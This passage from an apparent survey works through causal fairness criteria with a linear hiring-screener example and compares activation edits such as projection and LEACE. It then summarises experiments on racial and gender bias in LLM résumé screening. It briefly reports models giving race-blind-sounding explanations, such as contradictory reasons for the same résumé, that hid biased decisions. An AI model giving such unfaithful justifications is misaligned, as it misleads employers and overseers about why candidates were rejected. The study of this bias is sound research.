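Path-specific fairness judges whole paths instead of variables. Nabi and Shpitser define discrimination as an effect of the attribute along paths that people in the relevant field consider unfair. A physical fitness test, for example, may be a legitimate route from gender to a hiring decision in construction but not in accounting. The effect along the unfair paths compares two averages. In one, the variables on those paths respond to a change of race, and in the other nothing does:

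E[S(Q(0), P(1), F(1))] − E[S(Q(0), P(0), F(0))]

If qualification is admissible, this is 1.0. Nabi and Shpitser allow an upper and a lower limit on the effect, so a regulator could tolerate a small effect, but they regard complete removal as the most relevant case in practice.

Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, apply the same idea to individuals. They object that counterfactual fairness treats all of the attribute's influence as a problem. At Berkeley, for example, they do not consider the effect of gender through choice of department unfair. Their criterion requires that a person receive the same decision she would have received if her attribute had been different along the unfair paths only. With that change, the Black candidate would have scored 2.0 instead of 1.0.

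In a linear model, the effect along a path is the product of the coefficients on its arrows, and the effect along several paths is the sum of these products. Chiappa and Gillam use this to show that a single variable can carry both fair and unfair influence. In the variation where club members share interview questions, race affects qualification through both schooling and the club. An employer might accept the schooling route but reject the club route. The inadmissible effect would then be 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 1.2, part of which would pass through Q, an otherwise legitimate variable.

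Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, give a general formula that covers several of these criteria:

E[D_Π(a′) | W] = E[D | W]

D is the decision, Π is the set of forbidden paths, and D_Π(a′) is the decision after changing the attribute to a′ along those paths only. W is the information that defines which people to average over. If Π contains every path and W is the full record, the formula becomes counterfactual fairness.

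The table applies each criterion to the unedited screener.

| Criterion | Effect that must be zero | Size in the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No direct effect | Through the name | 0.6 |
| No proxy discrimination, with the name and club as proxies | Of setting both proxies from 0 to 1 | 1.0 |
| No unresolved discrimination, with Q resolving | Through everything except Q | 1.0 |
| Path-specific fairness, with Q admissible | Through the name and club | 1.0 |
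| Counterfactual fairness | Through every path | 1.5 |

Three of the criteria agree here only because every variable is labeled either a proxy or a resolving variable, and neither proxy affects qualification.

Kareem and Çeliktaş (2026), in *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems*, tested a path-specific measure on data where the correct result was known. They simulated 10,000 loan applicants whose overall statistics matched those of Palestinian banks, and built gender bias into some versions of the data. Their measure is the share of people whose decision flips when gender changes along the forbidden paths only. When gender affected approval only through admissible variables, the measure was zero, while a test of counterfactual fairness gave 0.06, above their limit of 0.05. When they added a direct penalty for gender, the path-specific measure rose to 0.430.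 These results confirm that the measure does what its definition implies, but they come from simulated data, and in a real bank the correct result is unknown.

Another family of criteria concerns the effects of the decision instead of the effects of race. Nilforoshan and colleagues describe three. Counterfactual equalized odds requires equal selection rates across groups, both among people who would succeed if selected and among people who would not. Counterfactual predictive parity requires that, among those rejected, the same share of each group would have succeeded if selected. Principal fairness requires equal selection rates across groups among people with the same pair of outcomes, one if selected and one if rejected. All three require knowing how rejected candidates would have performed, and the hiring example contains no measure of performance.

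### Splitting an observed gap

An auditor usually starts from a gap in average scores, without knowing its source. Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, decompose this gap, which they call the total variation, into direct, indirect and spurious parts. The spurious part comes from common causes. If region of birth affected both a person's race and the quality of local schools, for instance, it would produce a gap in qualification that race had not caused. In the hiring example nothing affects both race and the other variables, so the gap splits into

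1.5 = 0.6 (direct) + 0.9 (indirect) + 0 (spurious)

When the paths interact, the direct and indirect effects of the same move may not add up to the total effect. *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (2026) gives the total effect of moving from group 0 to group 1 as the direct effect of that move minus the indirect effect of the reverse move. In the hiring example, the direct effect is 0.6 and the reverse indirect effect is −0.9, so the total is 0.6 − (−0.9) = 1.5. The paper also applies the decomposition to Adult, a standard income dataset. The share of people with a low income was about 19 percentage points higher among women than among men, and the direct effect of gender accounted for about 16 of those points. The 16-point figure depends on the assumed graph, because any effect through an unrecorded mediator counts as part of the direct effect.

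The decomposition lets a fairness criterion treat the parts differently. *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (2023) requires each part, whether direct, indirect or spurious, to be zero unless business necessity justifies it. Plečko and Bareinboim prove that training a model to have no total variation, the overall gap between groups, is almost never enough to control the separate causal effects. For example, the earlier score Q + 0.4P − 0.9A averages zero in both groups only because a direct effect of −0.9 cancels an indirect effect of 0.9.

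### Whether data can confirm the graph

All of these numbers follow from the equations, which an analyst with real résumés would not have. Kilbertus and colleagues proved that no criterion based on data alone can generally determine whether even the best possible predictor exhibits unresolved discrimination. Their proof constructs two graphs that produce identical data. In the first, the protected attribute affects a feature X₁, X₁ affects the outcome, and the best predictor is X₁. In the second, the attribute affects the outcome, the outcome affects another feature X₂, and the best predictor is the sum of X₂ and the attribute. That sum always equals X₁, so the two predictors have the same output for everyone. If X₁ is a resolving variable, the predictor exhibits unresolved discrimination in the second graph but not in the first.

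Claims about individuals are harder still to confirm because, as Loftus and colleagues explained, even experiments cannot show which equations are right. This undermines the claim in Rosenblatt and Witter's (2022) *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that the two criteria are basically equivalent. Demographic parity requires only that the scores have the same distribution in every group, and it needs no causal graph. Silva (2024) replied, in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, that the equivalence holds only under strong causal assumptions.

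Silva's argument carries over to the hiring example. The equation Q = 0.5A + U assumes that a candidate would keep the same U if her race were different. Suppose instead that each person has two values, U₀ for life as a Black person and U₁ for life as a white person, with correlation ρ across people. Both values follow the same bell curve, and nobody lives both lives, so no data or experiment can measure ρ. The score Q − 0.5A satisfies demographic parity whatever ρ is. The Black candidate with a qualification of 0.8 has a score of 0.8. Had she been white, her score would have averaged 0.8ρ. If ρ is 1, her score would be 0.8 in both worlds, which satisfies counterfactual fairness. If ρ is 0, her score as a white person could fall anywhere on the bell curve.

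When the data cannot determine the exact value of a path-specific effect, one option is to report a range. *PC-Fairness* (2019) gives a method for calculating the upper and lower bounds. Another option is to make the assumptions public. Kareem and Çeliktaş propose that an institution publish its graph, with each path marked admissible or inadmissible, before it uses a model. They had two experts draw the graph independently. The experts' agreement was 0.81 on which arrows existed and 0.74 on which were admissible, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

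A published causal graph can still be wrong. In the version of the data with a direct penalty for gender, leaving the direct arrow out of the graph reduced measured harm from 0.430 to 0.012, so the audit missed the discrimination. Adding an incorrect arrow raised measured harm only from 0.430 to 0.445. An institution that wants a favorable audit therefore has a reason to draw too few arrows. Hidden common causes distorted the results less than the missing arrow did. Even with the strongest one simulated, the lower bound of the estimate was about 0.21, well above the threshold of 0.05.

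In the hiring example, the objection mostly concerns the half of the graph that describes society. Engineers can learn the screener's weights of 0.4 and 0.6 by editing résumés and rerunning the model, without a theory about race, but they need one to say that race raises club involvement by 1 and qualification by 0.5. If there is no common cause, these average effects equal the gaps between the groups, whatever the value of ρ. The claim that this particular candidate would have scored 2.5 does depend on ρ, and it rests on an assumption that no evidence could test.

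### Whether race is something one can change

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object to the arrows that lead out of race or sex in these graphs. Causal graphs assume modularity, which means that one equation can be changed without changing the others. In the Berkeley case, this implies that someone could change which departments women apply to without changing what it means to be a woman. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that this treats sex as a physical trait, like shoe size, that happens to have social consequences. In their view, many of those supposed consequences are part of what it is to be a woman in a given society, so they cannot be effects of it. These social meanings also make sex discrimination a distinctive moral wrong and not just an irrational reaction to a bodily feature. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann suggest replacing diagrams of what a social group causes with diagrams of what makes it up.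 People could then debate what counts as fair treatment of that group.

Mossé and colleagues made a similar point about race and schooling. In the hiring example, it would mean that the equation Q = 0.5A + U treats a component of race as a result of race. A related problem is that the counterfactual is incomplete. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out that before asking what a model would have predicted for someone of another race, one must choose which alternative worlds to consider and how to judge their closeness to the actual one. The candidate might have been white with the same parents' income, or white in the same neighborhood, and the model's predictions could differ between the two.

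Kusner and colleagues reply that it is counterproductive to deny that race and sex can be causes. They treat an intervention on race as shorthand for more specific changes, each of which may be possible even if nobody could make them all together. For example, they interpret randomizing the names on applications as an intervention on the perception of race. Kilbertus and colleagues avoid the problem because their proxy criterion requires changing only the proxies.

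These replies work for only some of the numbers in the example. Changing a name or a line about a club is a concrete act, so the effects of those details on the score do not depend on any theory of what race is. The 0.5 through qualification is harder to defend as an effect of race. One can still report that white candidates average 0.5 higher, but whether an employer may rely on that difference is then a moral question that we cannot answer from the graph. This weakens path-specific fairness only a little, because marking a path as admissible was always a moral judgment, but it weakens counterfactual fairness more, because that criterion needs the full 1.5 to be an effect of race on the individual.

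### Whether the criteria lead to bad decisions

Someone who accepts the graph and the counterfactuals might still not want to enforce the criteria. Nilforoshan and colleagues studied a college that can admit a fixed share of its applicants and sees only their race and test scores. In their simulation of 100,000 applicants, race affected educational opportunities, which affected both academic preparation and test scores. For each causal criterion, the best policy that satisfied it produced fewer graduates and less diversity than some other policy available to the college. Anyone who values graduates and is neutral toward diversity or favors it would therefore prefer the other policy, however much weight they give to admitting members of the disadvantaged group.

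They also proved that this holds beyond the simulation. For almost every distribution of applicants that meets some technical conditions, any policy that satisfies counterfactual equalized odds, principal fairness or path-specific fairness (which includes counterfactual fairness) has an alternative that everyone in this group would prefer. "Almost every" means that the exceptions form a negligible set in a precise mathematical sense.

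In the simulated college, counterfactual fairness required a lottery that gave every applicant the same chance of admission, whatever their test score. If the applicant with the highest chance has a 60 percent chance, counterfactual fairness requires her average chance, over all the test scores she might have had as a member of the other group, to be 60 percent too. No one's chance exceeds 60 percent, so each of those scores must also carry a 60 percent chance. If she could have had any score, everyone in the other group therefore has a 60 percent chance. The same argument, applied from that group back to hers, shows that everyone in her group does too. If the college also knew applicants' ages, and race did not affect age, it could admit people by age but still not by test score.

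The hiring example avoids this result only because it assumes a single U for each person, so changing race shifts everyone's qualification by exactly 0.5. An employer who used only race and qualification could interview white candidates above 1.5 and Black candidates above 1.0, and nobody's outcome would change with race. Nilforoshan and colleagues note this exception and expect it to be rare, since race probably affects different people's test scores by different amounts. In the version with two values of U, any correlation strictly between −1 and 1 would bring the lottery back.

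Their standard for a bad policy is open to dispute. *Unfair Utility Functions and First Steps Towards Improving Them* (2023) argues that the utility function, the formula for how much a decision-maker values each outcome, can be unfair. If a company measures merit by the ratings of prejudiced managers, a policy that does worse by those ratings is not necessarily worse. But the paper also gives a case in which every policy that satisfies counterfactual fairness seems intuitively unfair, so it offers the criterion little support. Another way to defend the criterion is to argue that candidates have a claim not to lose a job because of their race, even if honoring that claim leaves the employer with a less qualified and less diverse staff. The theorem does not refute this position, but it shows that acting on it can have bad results, including for the group it is meant to protect.

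The theorem does not cover the requirement of no direct effect, because it assumes that changing race alters different people's records in different ways, while a name swap leaves the rest of the record unchanged. It also concerns using the criteria as binding constraints, not as measurements. Nilforoshan and colleagues recommend that decision-makers state how much they value diversity and then choose the policy with the best expected results. An employer who took that advice could still use the effects of 0.6 and 0.4 to learn that the screener rewards names and club memberships, neither of which makes anyone better at the job.

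## Which criteria an edited model meets

The screener in the hiring example has three activations, Q (qualification), P (club involvement) and F (the race feature), which its last step adds with weights of 1, 0.4 and 0.6. The edits in this section change the activations and leave those weights alone, so every edited score has the form

S′ = qQ + pP + fF + constant

The three numbers q, p and f determine how much being white rather than Black raises the score. A name swap changes only F, by 1, so the name-swap effect is f. The inadmissible effect runs through the name and the club, so it is f + p. The total effect also includes the route through qualification, which race raises by 0.5, so it is f + p + 0.5q. A negative effect means the screener favors Black candidates.

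| Edit | Edited score, without constants | Name-swap effect | Inadmissible effect | Total effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Q + 0.4P + 0.6F | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Name feature set to a constant | Q + 0.4P | 0 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Orthogonal projection along the difference of averages | 0.67Q − 0.27P − 0.07F | −0.07 | −0.33 | 0 |
| LEACE | Q + 0.4P − 0.9F | −0.9 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Name and club features both set to constants | Q | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

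No edit has zeros in all three columns. Deleting the name feature satisfies only the requirement of no direct effect. Deleting the name and club features together satisfies that requirement, path-specific fairness and both of Kilbertus and colleagues' criteria, if qualification is an admissible path. It still fails counterfactual fairness. Projection and LEACE satisfy only counterfactual fairness.

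### Setting features to constants

If engineers set F to a constant c, the score becomes Q + 0.4P + 0.6c. Changing the name no longer changes the score, but race still adds 0.4 through the club and 0.5 through qualification. The Black candidate with a qualification of 0.8 and a club involvement of 0.5 scores 1.0 when c is 0. She would have scored 1.9 if her race, and everything it affects, had been different. An auditor who relied on name swaps would find no remaining bias, although the total effect of race had fallen by only 40 percent.

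Setting the club feature to a constant as well leaves a score that depends only on qualification. The same candidate scores 0.8 and would have scored 1.3 had they been white. Whether the remaining difference of 0.5 is a fault depends on whether one accepts race affecting the score through qualification. This edit requires someone to decide that the club is a proxy and qualification is not, whereas projection and LEACE need only résumés labeled by race.

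### Projection and cancellation

The difference between the groups' average activations is 0.5 for Q, 1 for P and 1 for F. The length of this vector is √(0.25 + 1 + 1) = 1.5, so the direction of length 1 is

u = (1/3, 2/3, 2/3)

The projection removes each résumé's value along u. Its effect on the score depends on how much the screener's weights point in that direction:

1 × 1/3 + 0.4 × 2/3 + 0.6 × 2/3 = 1

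Projecting the activations therefore has the same effect as subtracting u once from the weights, which gives 1 − 1/3 = 0.67, 0.4 − 2/3 = −0.27 and 0.6 − 2/3 = −0.07. Race now adds 0.33 through qualification and subtracts 0.27 through the club and 0.07 through the name, for a total effect of zero.

Race still affects the score through all three routes, but the projection has reversed the sign of two of them so that they offset the third. The screener now penalizes club members of either race, although the club has nothing to do with the job, and it gives qualification a third less weight. The edit also changes the ranking of candidates of the same race. Suppose a second Black candidate has a qualification of 0.7 and no club involvement. The edit lowers her score from 0.7 to 0.47 and the first candidate's from 1.0 to 0.4, so she now ranks higher.

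The individual effects under projection also depend on the arbitrary scale on which the network stores each variable. If it stored club involvement at twice the scale and gave it half the weight, the unedited scores would be the same. But after projection, the name-swap effect would be 0.31 instead of −0.07, and the inadmissible effect would be −0.43 instead of −0.33. Only the total effect would be unchanged, at zero. A small name-swap effect after projection may therefore be a coincidence.

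Effects can also cancel this way in society, before anyone edits a model. Plečko and Bareinboim describe a company that hires accountants based on a test. Women score higher than men of the same age, and older candidates score higher than younger ones. But women tend to leave the profession earlier, so the female candidates are younger, and women's and men's scores have the same distribution. The company hires women and men at equal rates because the effect of sex through the test cancels an opposite effect of the historical link between sex and age. Each effect is 14 percentage points. An eraser fitted to the test scores would change nothing, because the averages are already equal. Whether the outcome is fair depends partly on why women leave early, which cannot be learned from the scores.

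### LEACE as a group adjustment

LEACE's estimate of how strongly a résumé is associated with one group gives more weight to activations that indicate the group reliably. In the hiring example, Q and P vary a great deal among people of the same race, while F doesn't vary at all. LEACE therefore gives F all of the weight, and its estimate is simply F − ½. The edit becomes

h′ = h − (F − ½)(0.5, 1, 1)

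The screener's weights turn the vector (0.5, 1, 1) into 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.5 points. LEACE therefore subtracts 0.75 points from every candidate whose name reads as white and adds 0.75 points for every candidate whose name reads as Black. The result is

S′ = Q + 0.4P − 0.9F + 0.75 = U + 0.4V + 0.75

Apart from the constant, this is the score an employer would get from Kusner and colleagues' method, which uses only the parts of a record that race does not affect. LEACE produces the same score without a causal graph. It also keeps the order of candidates within each group, because everyone in a group receives the same adjustment.

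Projection also estimates race, as (2Q + 4P + 4F)/9, and subtracts 1.5 times the estimate from the score. Because that estimate uses qualification and club involvement, projection penalizes people for having records that look typical of white candidates. LEACE uses the most reliable signal available, so it disturbs the rest of the record less. Belrose and colleagues prove in *LEACE* that their edit is the smallest possible under a whole family of distance measures at once, so rescaling an activation does not affect it.

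The adjustment resembles the one in Kusner and colleagues' red-car example, where the insurer adds race to a linear model. The insurer's method works only if race has no effect on accidents. Otherwise, the regression reproduces that effect. LEACE does not have this limitation because it requires equal averages regardless of the outcome data.

A model that uses race to remove its effect will fail a name-swap test. With LEACE, the Black candidate scores 1.75. If she changes only her name, she scores 0.85, and an auditor would report a bias of 0.9 against white names. If everything that race affects changes along with the name, she scores 1.75 again. The appendix to *Counterfactual Fairness* explains that holding the record fixed in effect compares her with a different person. She has U = 0.8 and V = 0.5, but a white candidate with the same record has U = 0.3 and V = −0.5.

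Silva argues for treating applicants with equal records differently. Suppose a disability can only lower a person's grades, and two applicants have the same grades, one with the disability and one without. The applicant with the disability would have done at least as well without it, and the other would have done no better with it. Any score that rises with an applicant's grades in both cases must therefore rank the applicant with the disability at least as high. Silva also raises the objection that the disadvantage may continue after admission, so the applicant could still face a higher risk of failing. Silva suggests that institutions share that risk, for example by making it easy to transfer to another program, rather than reject people because of it.

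Using race in this way is common among methods that aim for equal outcomes. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) cites two earlier results showing that the most useful decision rule with equal selection rates generally needs the protected attribute when it makes a decision, not just during training. Loftus and colleagues note that demographic parity can often require treating otherwise similar people differently, which the law forbids in some cases. With LEACE, this use of race can go unnoticed because the employer never enters anyone's race. The network infers it from the name, and the edit acts on that inference.

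### Why no edit meets every criterion

The pattern in the table is not a weakness of these particular edits. Let S′(i, j) be the average edited score when qualification takes the values it would have under race i, and the name and club take the values they would have under race j. Then

S′(1, 1) − S′(0, 0) = [S′(1, 1) − S′(0, 1)] + [S′(0, 1) − S′(0, 0)]

The left side is the total effect, and the last bracket is the inadmissible effect. If both are zero, the remaining bracket is zero too. That bracket is the effect of race through qualification, for people who already have the names and club memberships of white candidates. So as long as race has an effect through qualification, no edit can make both the total and inadmissible effects zero. The proof only adds and subtracts a single term, so it holds even if the screener or society is nonlinear.

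In the linear example, the remaining bracket is 0.5q, so any edit that keeps the weight on qualification at 1 leaves the total effect 0.5 larger than the inadmissible effect. Projection narrows the difference to 0.33, but only because it cuts the weight on qualification to two thirds. The screener would have to ignore qualification to eliminate the difference.

To avoid this by using only the part of qualification that is unrelated to race, Q − 0.5A, the screener would have to get A from the résumé, which shows race only through the name and the club. If it uses the name, the score becomes Q − 0.5F, with a total effect of 0 and an inadmissible effect of −0.5, the same values as for LEACE.

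One could also declare the route through the name admissible. Nilforoshan and colleagues mention that someone might want to let an admissions committee consider race directly, as affirmative action, while blocking its indirect influence through biased tests. But if the route through the club is the only forbidden one, LEACE still has a forbidden effect of 0.4, because it cancels the club's effect on average but leaves its weight at 0.4.

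Effects along different forbidden paths can also cancel each other within the inadmissible effect. If engineers applied LEACE only to the name and club features, the score would be Q + 0.4P − 0.4F. Club membership would still raise the score by 0.4 and a white name would lower it by 0.4, so the inadmissible effect would be zero. By that measure, the model would satisfy path-specific fairness just as it would if both features were deleted. To rule this out, a criterion must require each forbidden path to have no effect on its own.

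Edström, Barros and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning*, define fairness in this stricter way. They begin with a risk score for people convicted of crimes, which should use the number of prior offenses but not age or race. Because prior offenses are related to both, the score cannot be independent of age and race unless it also drops prior offenses. They therefore replace overall independence with two conditions. Each forbidden path must have no effect on the prediction, and each permitted path must have the same effect on the prediction as on the real outcome. They express both conditions as derivatives, which suits attributes such as age that vary continuously.

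These conditions would distinguish the edits in the table more clearly. Suppose one unit of qualification adds one point to job performance and nothing else affects it. Deleting the name and club features then satisfies both conditions. LEACE gives qualification the right weight but leaves effects through the name and the club. Projection leaves those effects too, and gives qualification too little weight. Someone who regards the unequal qualifications as the result of past injustice will not accept this ranking, because it depends on the assumption that the screener's scores should reflect the full effect of qualification.

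Plečko and Bareinboim's theorem that closing the gap between groups almost never removes the separate causal effects rests on a formula much like LEACE's. Let a be the best linear weights without any fairness constraint, and let c be the difference between the groups' averages. Their theorem gives the best weights with no gap as

a − (cᵀa / cᵀΣ⁻¹c) Σ⁻¹c

LEACE changes a fixed set of weights by the same formula as their theorem, except that Σ contains covariances in LEACE and average products in the theorem. In a linear causal graph, the direct, indirect and spurious effects are all zero only if the strengths of the arrows satisfy a set of polynomial equations, and the solutions have zero volume in the space of possible strengths.

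The choice between edits also affects how much the scores change. *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* (2024) measures how much the mean squared error increases when a linear predictor must have no direct effect, no indirect effect, or neither. The hiring example has no outcome to predict, but one can compare the edited scores with the original ones after giving them the same average. The mean squared change is 0.09 for deleting the name feature, 0.41 for deleting the name and the club, 0.56 for LEACE and 1.12 for projection. LEACE and projection both bring the total effect to zero, but projection changes the scores twice as much. These figures don't measure lost accuracy, because the original score was biased.

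### What the numbers assume

Race in the hiring example adds a fixed amount to everyone's record. After LEACE or projection, the activations therefore depend only on U and V, and no later calculation, however complicated, can recover race from them. This fails if race also affects how much people vary. Suppose that

Q = 0.5A + (1 + 0.5A)U

so that qualifications are more spread out among white candidates. LEACE still makes the averages equal. But with a cutoff 1.5 points above the average, about 8 percent of Black candidates and 17 percent of white candidates would pass. A Black candidate with U = 0.8 would have scored 0.4 higher as a white candidate, and one with U = −0.8 would have scored 0.4 lower. The average total effect is zero, but the edited screener violates counterfactual fairness. A later layer that squared the qualification activation could also tell the groups apart.

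Another assumption is that nothing affects both race and the rest of the record. In the hiring example, suppose the region where a family lives is related to race and also affects schooling. Suppose this widens the gap in qualification from 0.5 to 0.8. The gap in scores becomes 1.8, but race still causes only 1.5 of it. LEACE doesn't distinguish the causes of the gap, so it subtracts all 1.8, including the 0.3 due to region. The groups then have equal average scores, but the total causal effect of being white is −0.3.

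The name feature in the example is also unrealistically accurate. If F were race plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, LEACE would no longer rely on the name alone. It would take part of its estimate of race from qualification and the club, and the edited score would be

0.86Q + 0.11P − 0.54F

The name-swap effect would be −0.54 (for a swap that changes F by 1), the inadmissible effect would be −0.43, and the total effect would still be 0. LEACE would then have some of the same faults as projection, because it would give qualification less weight than before and could change the order of candidates within a group. A white candidate whose name reads as Black would also receive most of the upward adjustment intended for Black candidates.

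Deleting the name and club features relies on a different assumption, that the club does not affect qualification. In the variation where club members share interview questions, each unit of involvement raises measured qualification (Q) by 0.2. Deleting both features would then leave an inadmissible effect of 0.2 and a total effect of 0.7, because part of the club's influence would still reach the score through Q.

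Finally, the table assumes that nobody retrains the last step of the screener. This assumption fails if engineers edit the activations and then refit the weights to match the old, biased scores as closely as possible.

| Edit, followed by refitting | Name-swap effect | Inadmissible effect | Total effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Name feature set to a constant | 0 | 0.51 | 1.04 |
| Orthogonal projection | −0.9 | −0.5 | 0 |
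| LEACE | −0.9 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Name and club features both set to constants | 0 | 0 | 0.56 |

Refitting without the name feature raises the weight on the club from 0.4 to 0.51 and on qualification from 1 to 1.06, because both help predict the race bonus in the old scores. Refitting without the club as well raises the weight on qualification to 1.12 for the same reason. An edit that stops the screener from using race directly can therefore make it use qualification partly as a proxy for race.

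Refitting the screener after a projection gives the same score as LEACE. After a projection, the available scores are exactly those with equal group averages, and the closest of these to the old score is Q + 0.4P − 0.9F, so the screener learns the group adjustment through refitting alone. The total effect stays at zero for both edits because linear guardedness gives every linear score equal group averages.

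### Whether counterfactual fairness is only demographic parity

In the hiring example, the two edits that satisfy counterfactual fairness also give Black and white candidates the same distribution of scores, which is demographic parity. Rosenblatt and Witter argue that the two criteria are basically equivalent in general. If they are right, an auditor could fill in the last column of the table from group averages, without the causal graph.

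Half of their argument holds if the background factors are independent of race. If a score is counterfactually fair, each person's score has the same distribution whichever race one assigns to them. Averaging over everyone then gives the same distribution for each group. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves a version of this for graduate admissions, assuming that no common cause affects both sex and admission. A gap between groups is therefore enough to show that a model violates counterfactual fairness. The screener that has lost only its name feature still has a gap of 0.9, so one can reject it without knowing the effects along the individual paths.

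Silva accepts this half for the simplest causal graphs but not in general. If the region where a family lives is related to race and affects qualification, a counterfactually fair score may use the influence of region. In the version of the hiring example with a wider gap, race has no total effect on the score Q + 0.4P − 0.9F, but the score still differs between the groups by 0.3. Removing that difference with LEACE would create an effect of race, so the two criteria require different edits in this case.

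The dispute is mainly about the converse claim, that a score with demographic parity is also counterfactually fair. Rosenblatt and Witter start with any score that has the same distribution in every group. They define this score as the person's hidden background factor and let the predictor output that factor. By definition, changing the person's race does not change the factor, so the prediction stays the same. Silva objects that this treats a mathematical construction as a cause. Calling a number a "background factor" does not show that it would have stayed the same had the person's race been different.

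Rosenblatt and Witter state that their proof covers the case where someone has a predictor but no causal model, and can build one of their choice. With that freedom, the result is correct but shows little about fairness. An employer accused of treating a candidate differently because of her race could respond by choosing a causal model in which a different race would not have changed her score. Silva's objection is therefore the stronger argument if counterfactual fairness is meant to be a claim about actual people.

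Their experiments on the law-school data also count against treating the criteria as equivalent. Rosenblatt and Witter compared Kusner and colleagues' methods with a simple adjustment that standardizes scores within each group:

new score = μ + σ(old score − group average) / group standard deviation

Here μ and σ are the average and standard deviation for everyone. This method is close to what LEACE does in the hiring example, except that it also equalizes the spread. Its typical prediction error was 0.919, compared with 0.936 for the causal model with a hidden knowledge variable and 0.881 for a model without fairness constraints. Statistical tests found no sign of a group difference for either of the first two methods, but these two methods ranked people within the same group very differently. Rosenblatt and Witter found this surprising and proposed that a fair method should also be required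 to preserve the original order within each group.

The disagreement is less surprising if demographic parity does not determine what happens to individuals. In the hiring example, projection and LEACE both give the groups identical distributions, but they can rank the same two Black candidates in opposite orders. The extra requirement would favor LEACE, which preserves the original order. But that order is only worth preserving if the original score ranked people correctly within each group. The unedited screener gave points for belonging to an irrelevant club, and LEACE keeps that mistake.

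Silva adds that for any predictor with demographic parity, an adversary can find a causal model that fits all the data and in which the predictor is not counterfactually fair.

For LEACE, one such model is the earlier version of the example in which each person has two values of U, one for each race. If the two values have a correlation of 0.5, LEACE produces the same scores as before, with the same distribution in each group. But the Black candidate who scores 1.75 would now have scored 1.35 on average as a white candidate.

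## What experiments on edited models have measured

Every equation in the hiring example is known, so the effect of an edit can be calculated. With a real language model, researchers have to edit the activations, change something about the candidate and compare the decisions. The causal criterion they test depends on what they change. Most studies change only a name or a stated race, which tests for a direct effect.

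### Name swaps with a realistic employer

Karvonen and Marks ran the most realistic hiring test of an edit. They took 111 IT résumés, gave each one names and pronouns that suggested different races and genders, and asked models whether to interview the candidate. They measured bias as the difference in interview rates between versions of the same résumés, averaged over their four anti-bias instructions.

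In the plain setting, the four open models Karvonen and Marks tested showed gaps of about 2 points or less. Adding text from Meta's careers page raised the gap for Mistral Small 24B to 11 points. Three commercial models (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points. Asking commercial models to write out their reasoning before answering removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt also demanded candidates from the top 10 percent. The gaps favored Black and female candidates. Gaps of similar size remained after Karvonen and Marks deleted the phrases in Meta's text that praise varied backgrounds, a possible reason for that direction.

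They edited only the open models, because an edit requires access to the activations. They applied the midpoint edit to both race and gender at every layer and token. Gaps then typically fell below 1 point and always stayed below 2.5, both with Meta's text and with a prompt that combined text from General Motors with the top-10-percent rule.

These results bear on the requirement of no direct effect, but only on average, because opposite biases on different résumés would cancel out.

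The models' written explanations never mentioned race or gender, so they would not have exposed the original bias. In one example, Claude 4 Sonnet received the same résumé under two names. It recommended interviewing Tamika Williams on the grounds that her government IT skills were transferable. It rejected Todd Baker, partly on the grounds that his experience was mostly in government and the military.

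### A college in place of a name

Karvonen and Marks also tested a clue to race that remains after an employer removes the candidate's name. They anonymized the résumés and added one line saying that the candidate was an active member of a college's alumni tech network. The college was either historically Black (Howard in Washington or Morehouse in Atlanta) or predominantly white (Georgetown in Washington or Emory in Atlanta). Karvonen and Marks considered the four broadly comparable in academic standing. The unedited models favored candidates from the historically Black colleges by up to 7.6 points. After the edit, the gaps were typically below 2.5 points.

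This experiment comes close to the test for proxy discrimination as Kilbertus and colleagues define it, because the researchers set the proxy themselves and left the rest of the résumé unchanged. The result is better than the hiring example would predict, since deleting the name feature there left the club's effect of 0.4 unchanged because the screener gave the club its own weight. Karvonen and Marks derived their directions without any college lines, yet the edit still worked on college lines. A likely explanation is that these models infer race from the college and represent it along much the same direction as race inferred from a name.

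Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that the college line could also convey prestige or region. Their best evidence that race is responsible is that editing out a direction fitted to race in unrelated texts removed most of the gap. This evidence is good but not conclusive, because the direction is a difference of averages, which can capture more than race. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), which tested 18 models on anonymized résumés, faced a similar ambiguity. Models might score a candidate higher for speaking Mandarin or joining a robotics club because of the associated ethnicity, or because some jobs call for those skills.

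### What the edit costs

An edit that equalizes decisions may damage the model in other ways. Karvonen and Marks measured general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects. They also recorded the share of all candidates each model would interview in the realistic setting. All figures are percentages.

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Interview rate before | Interview rate after |
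| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.92 | 79.82 | 39.7 | 32.9 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.67 | 75.19 | 79.6 | 79.3 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.29 | 76.18 | 83.1 | 86.7 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.19 | 69.48 | 53.5 | 67.0 |

The two Gemma-3 models lost the most on MMLU. They were also the models that zero ablation had left unable to give valid answers. Karvonen and Marks suggest that Gemma-3's unusually large activations may be the cause.

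In the plain setting, where the models had little bias to remove, the edit changed interview rates by at most 1.8 points. Karvonen and Marks therefore attribute the larger changes in the realistic setting mainly to the correction of bias. That cannot fully explain the change in Gemma-3 12B. If the racial and gender gaps were each at most 12 points and simply added up, the most favored group's rate would be at most 12 points above the average. Raising everyone to that rate would add at most 12 points to the average, but the edit added 13.5, so it must also have made the model more lenient in general. A name-swap test cannot detect this leniency because it applies to both versions of a résumé. The leniency violates no causal fairness criterion, but it would matter to an employer who wants a short list.

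### Smaller models and changed prompts

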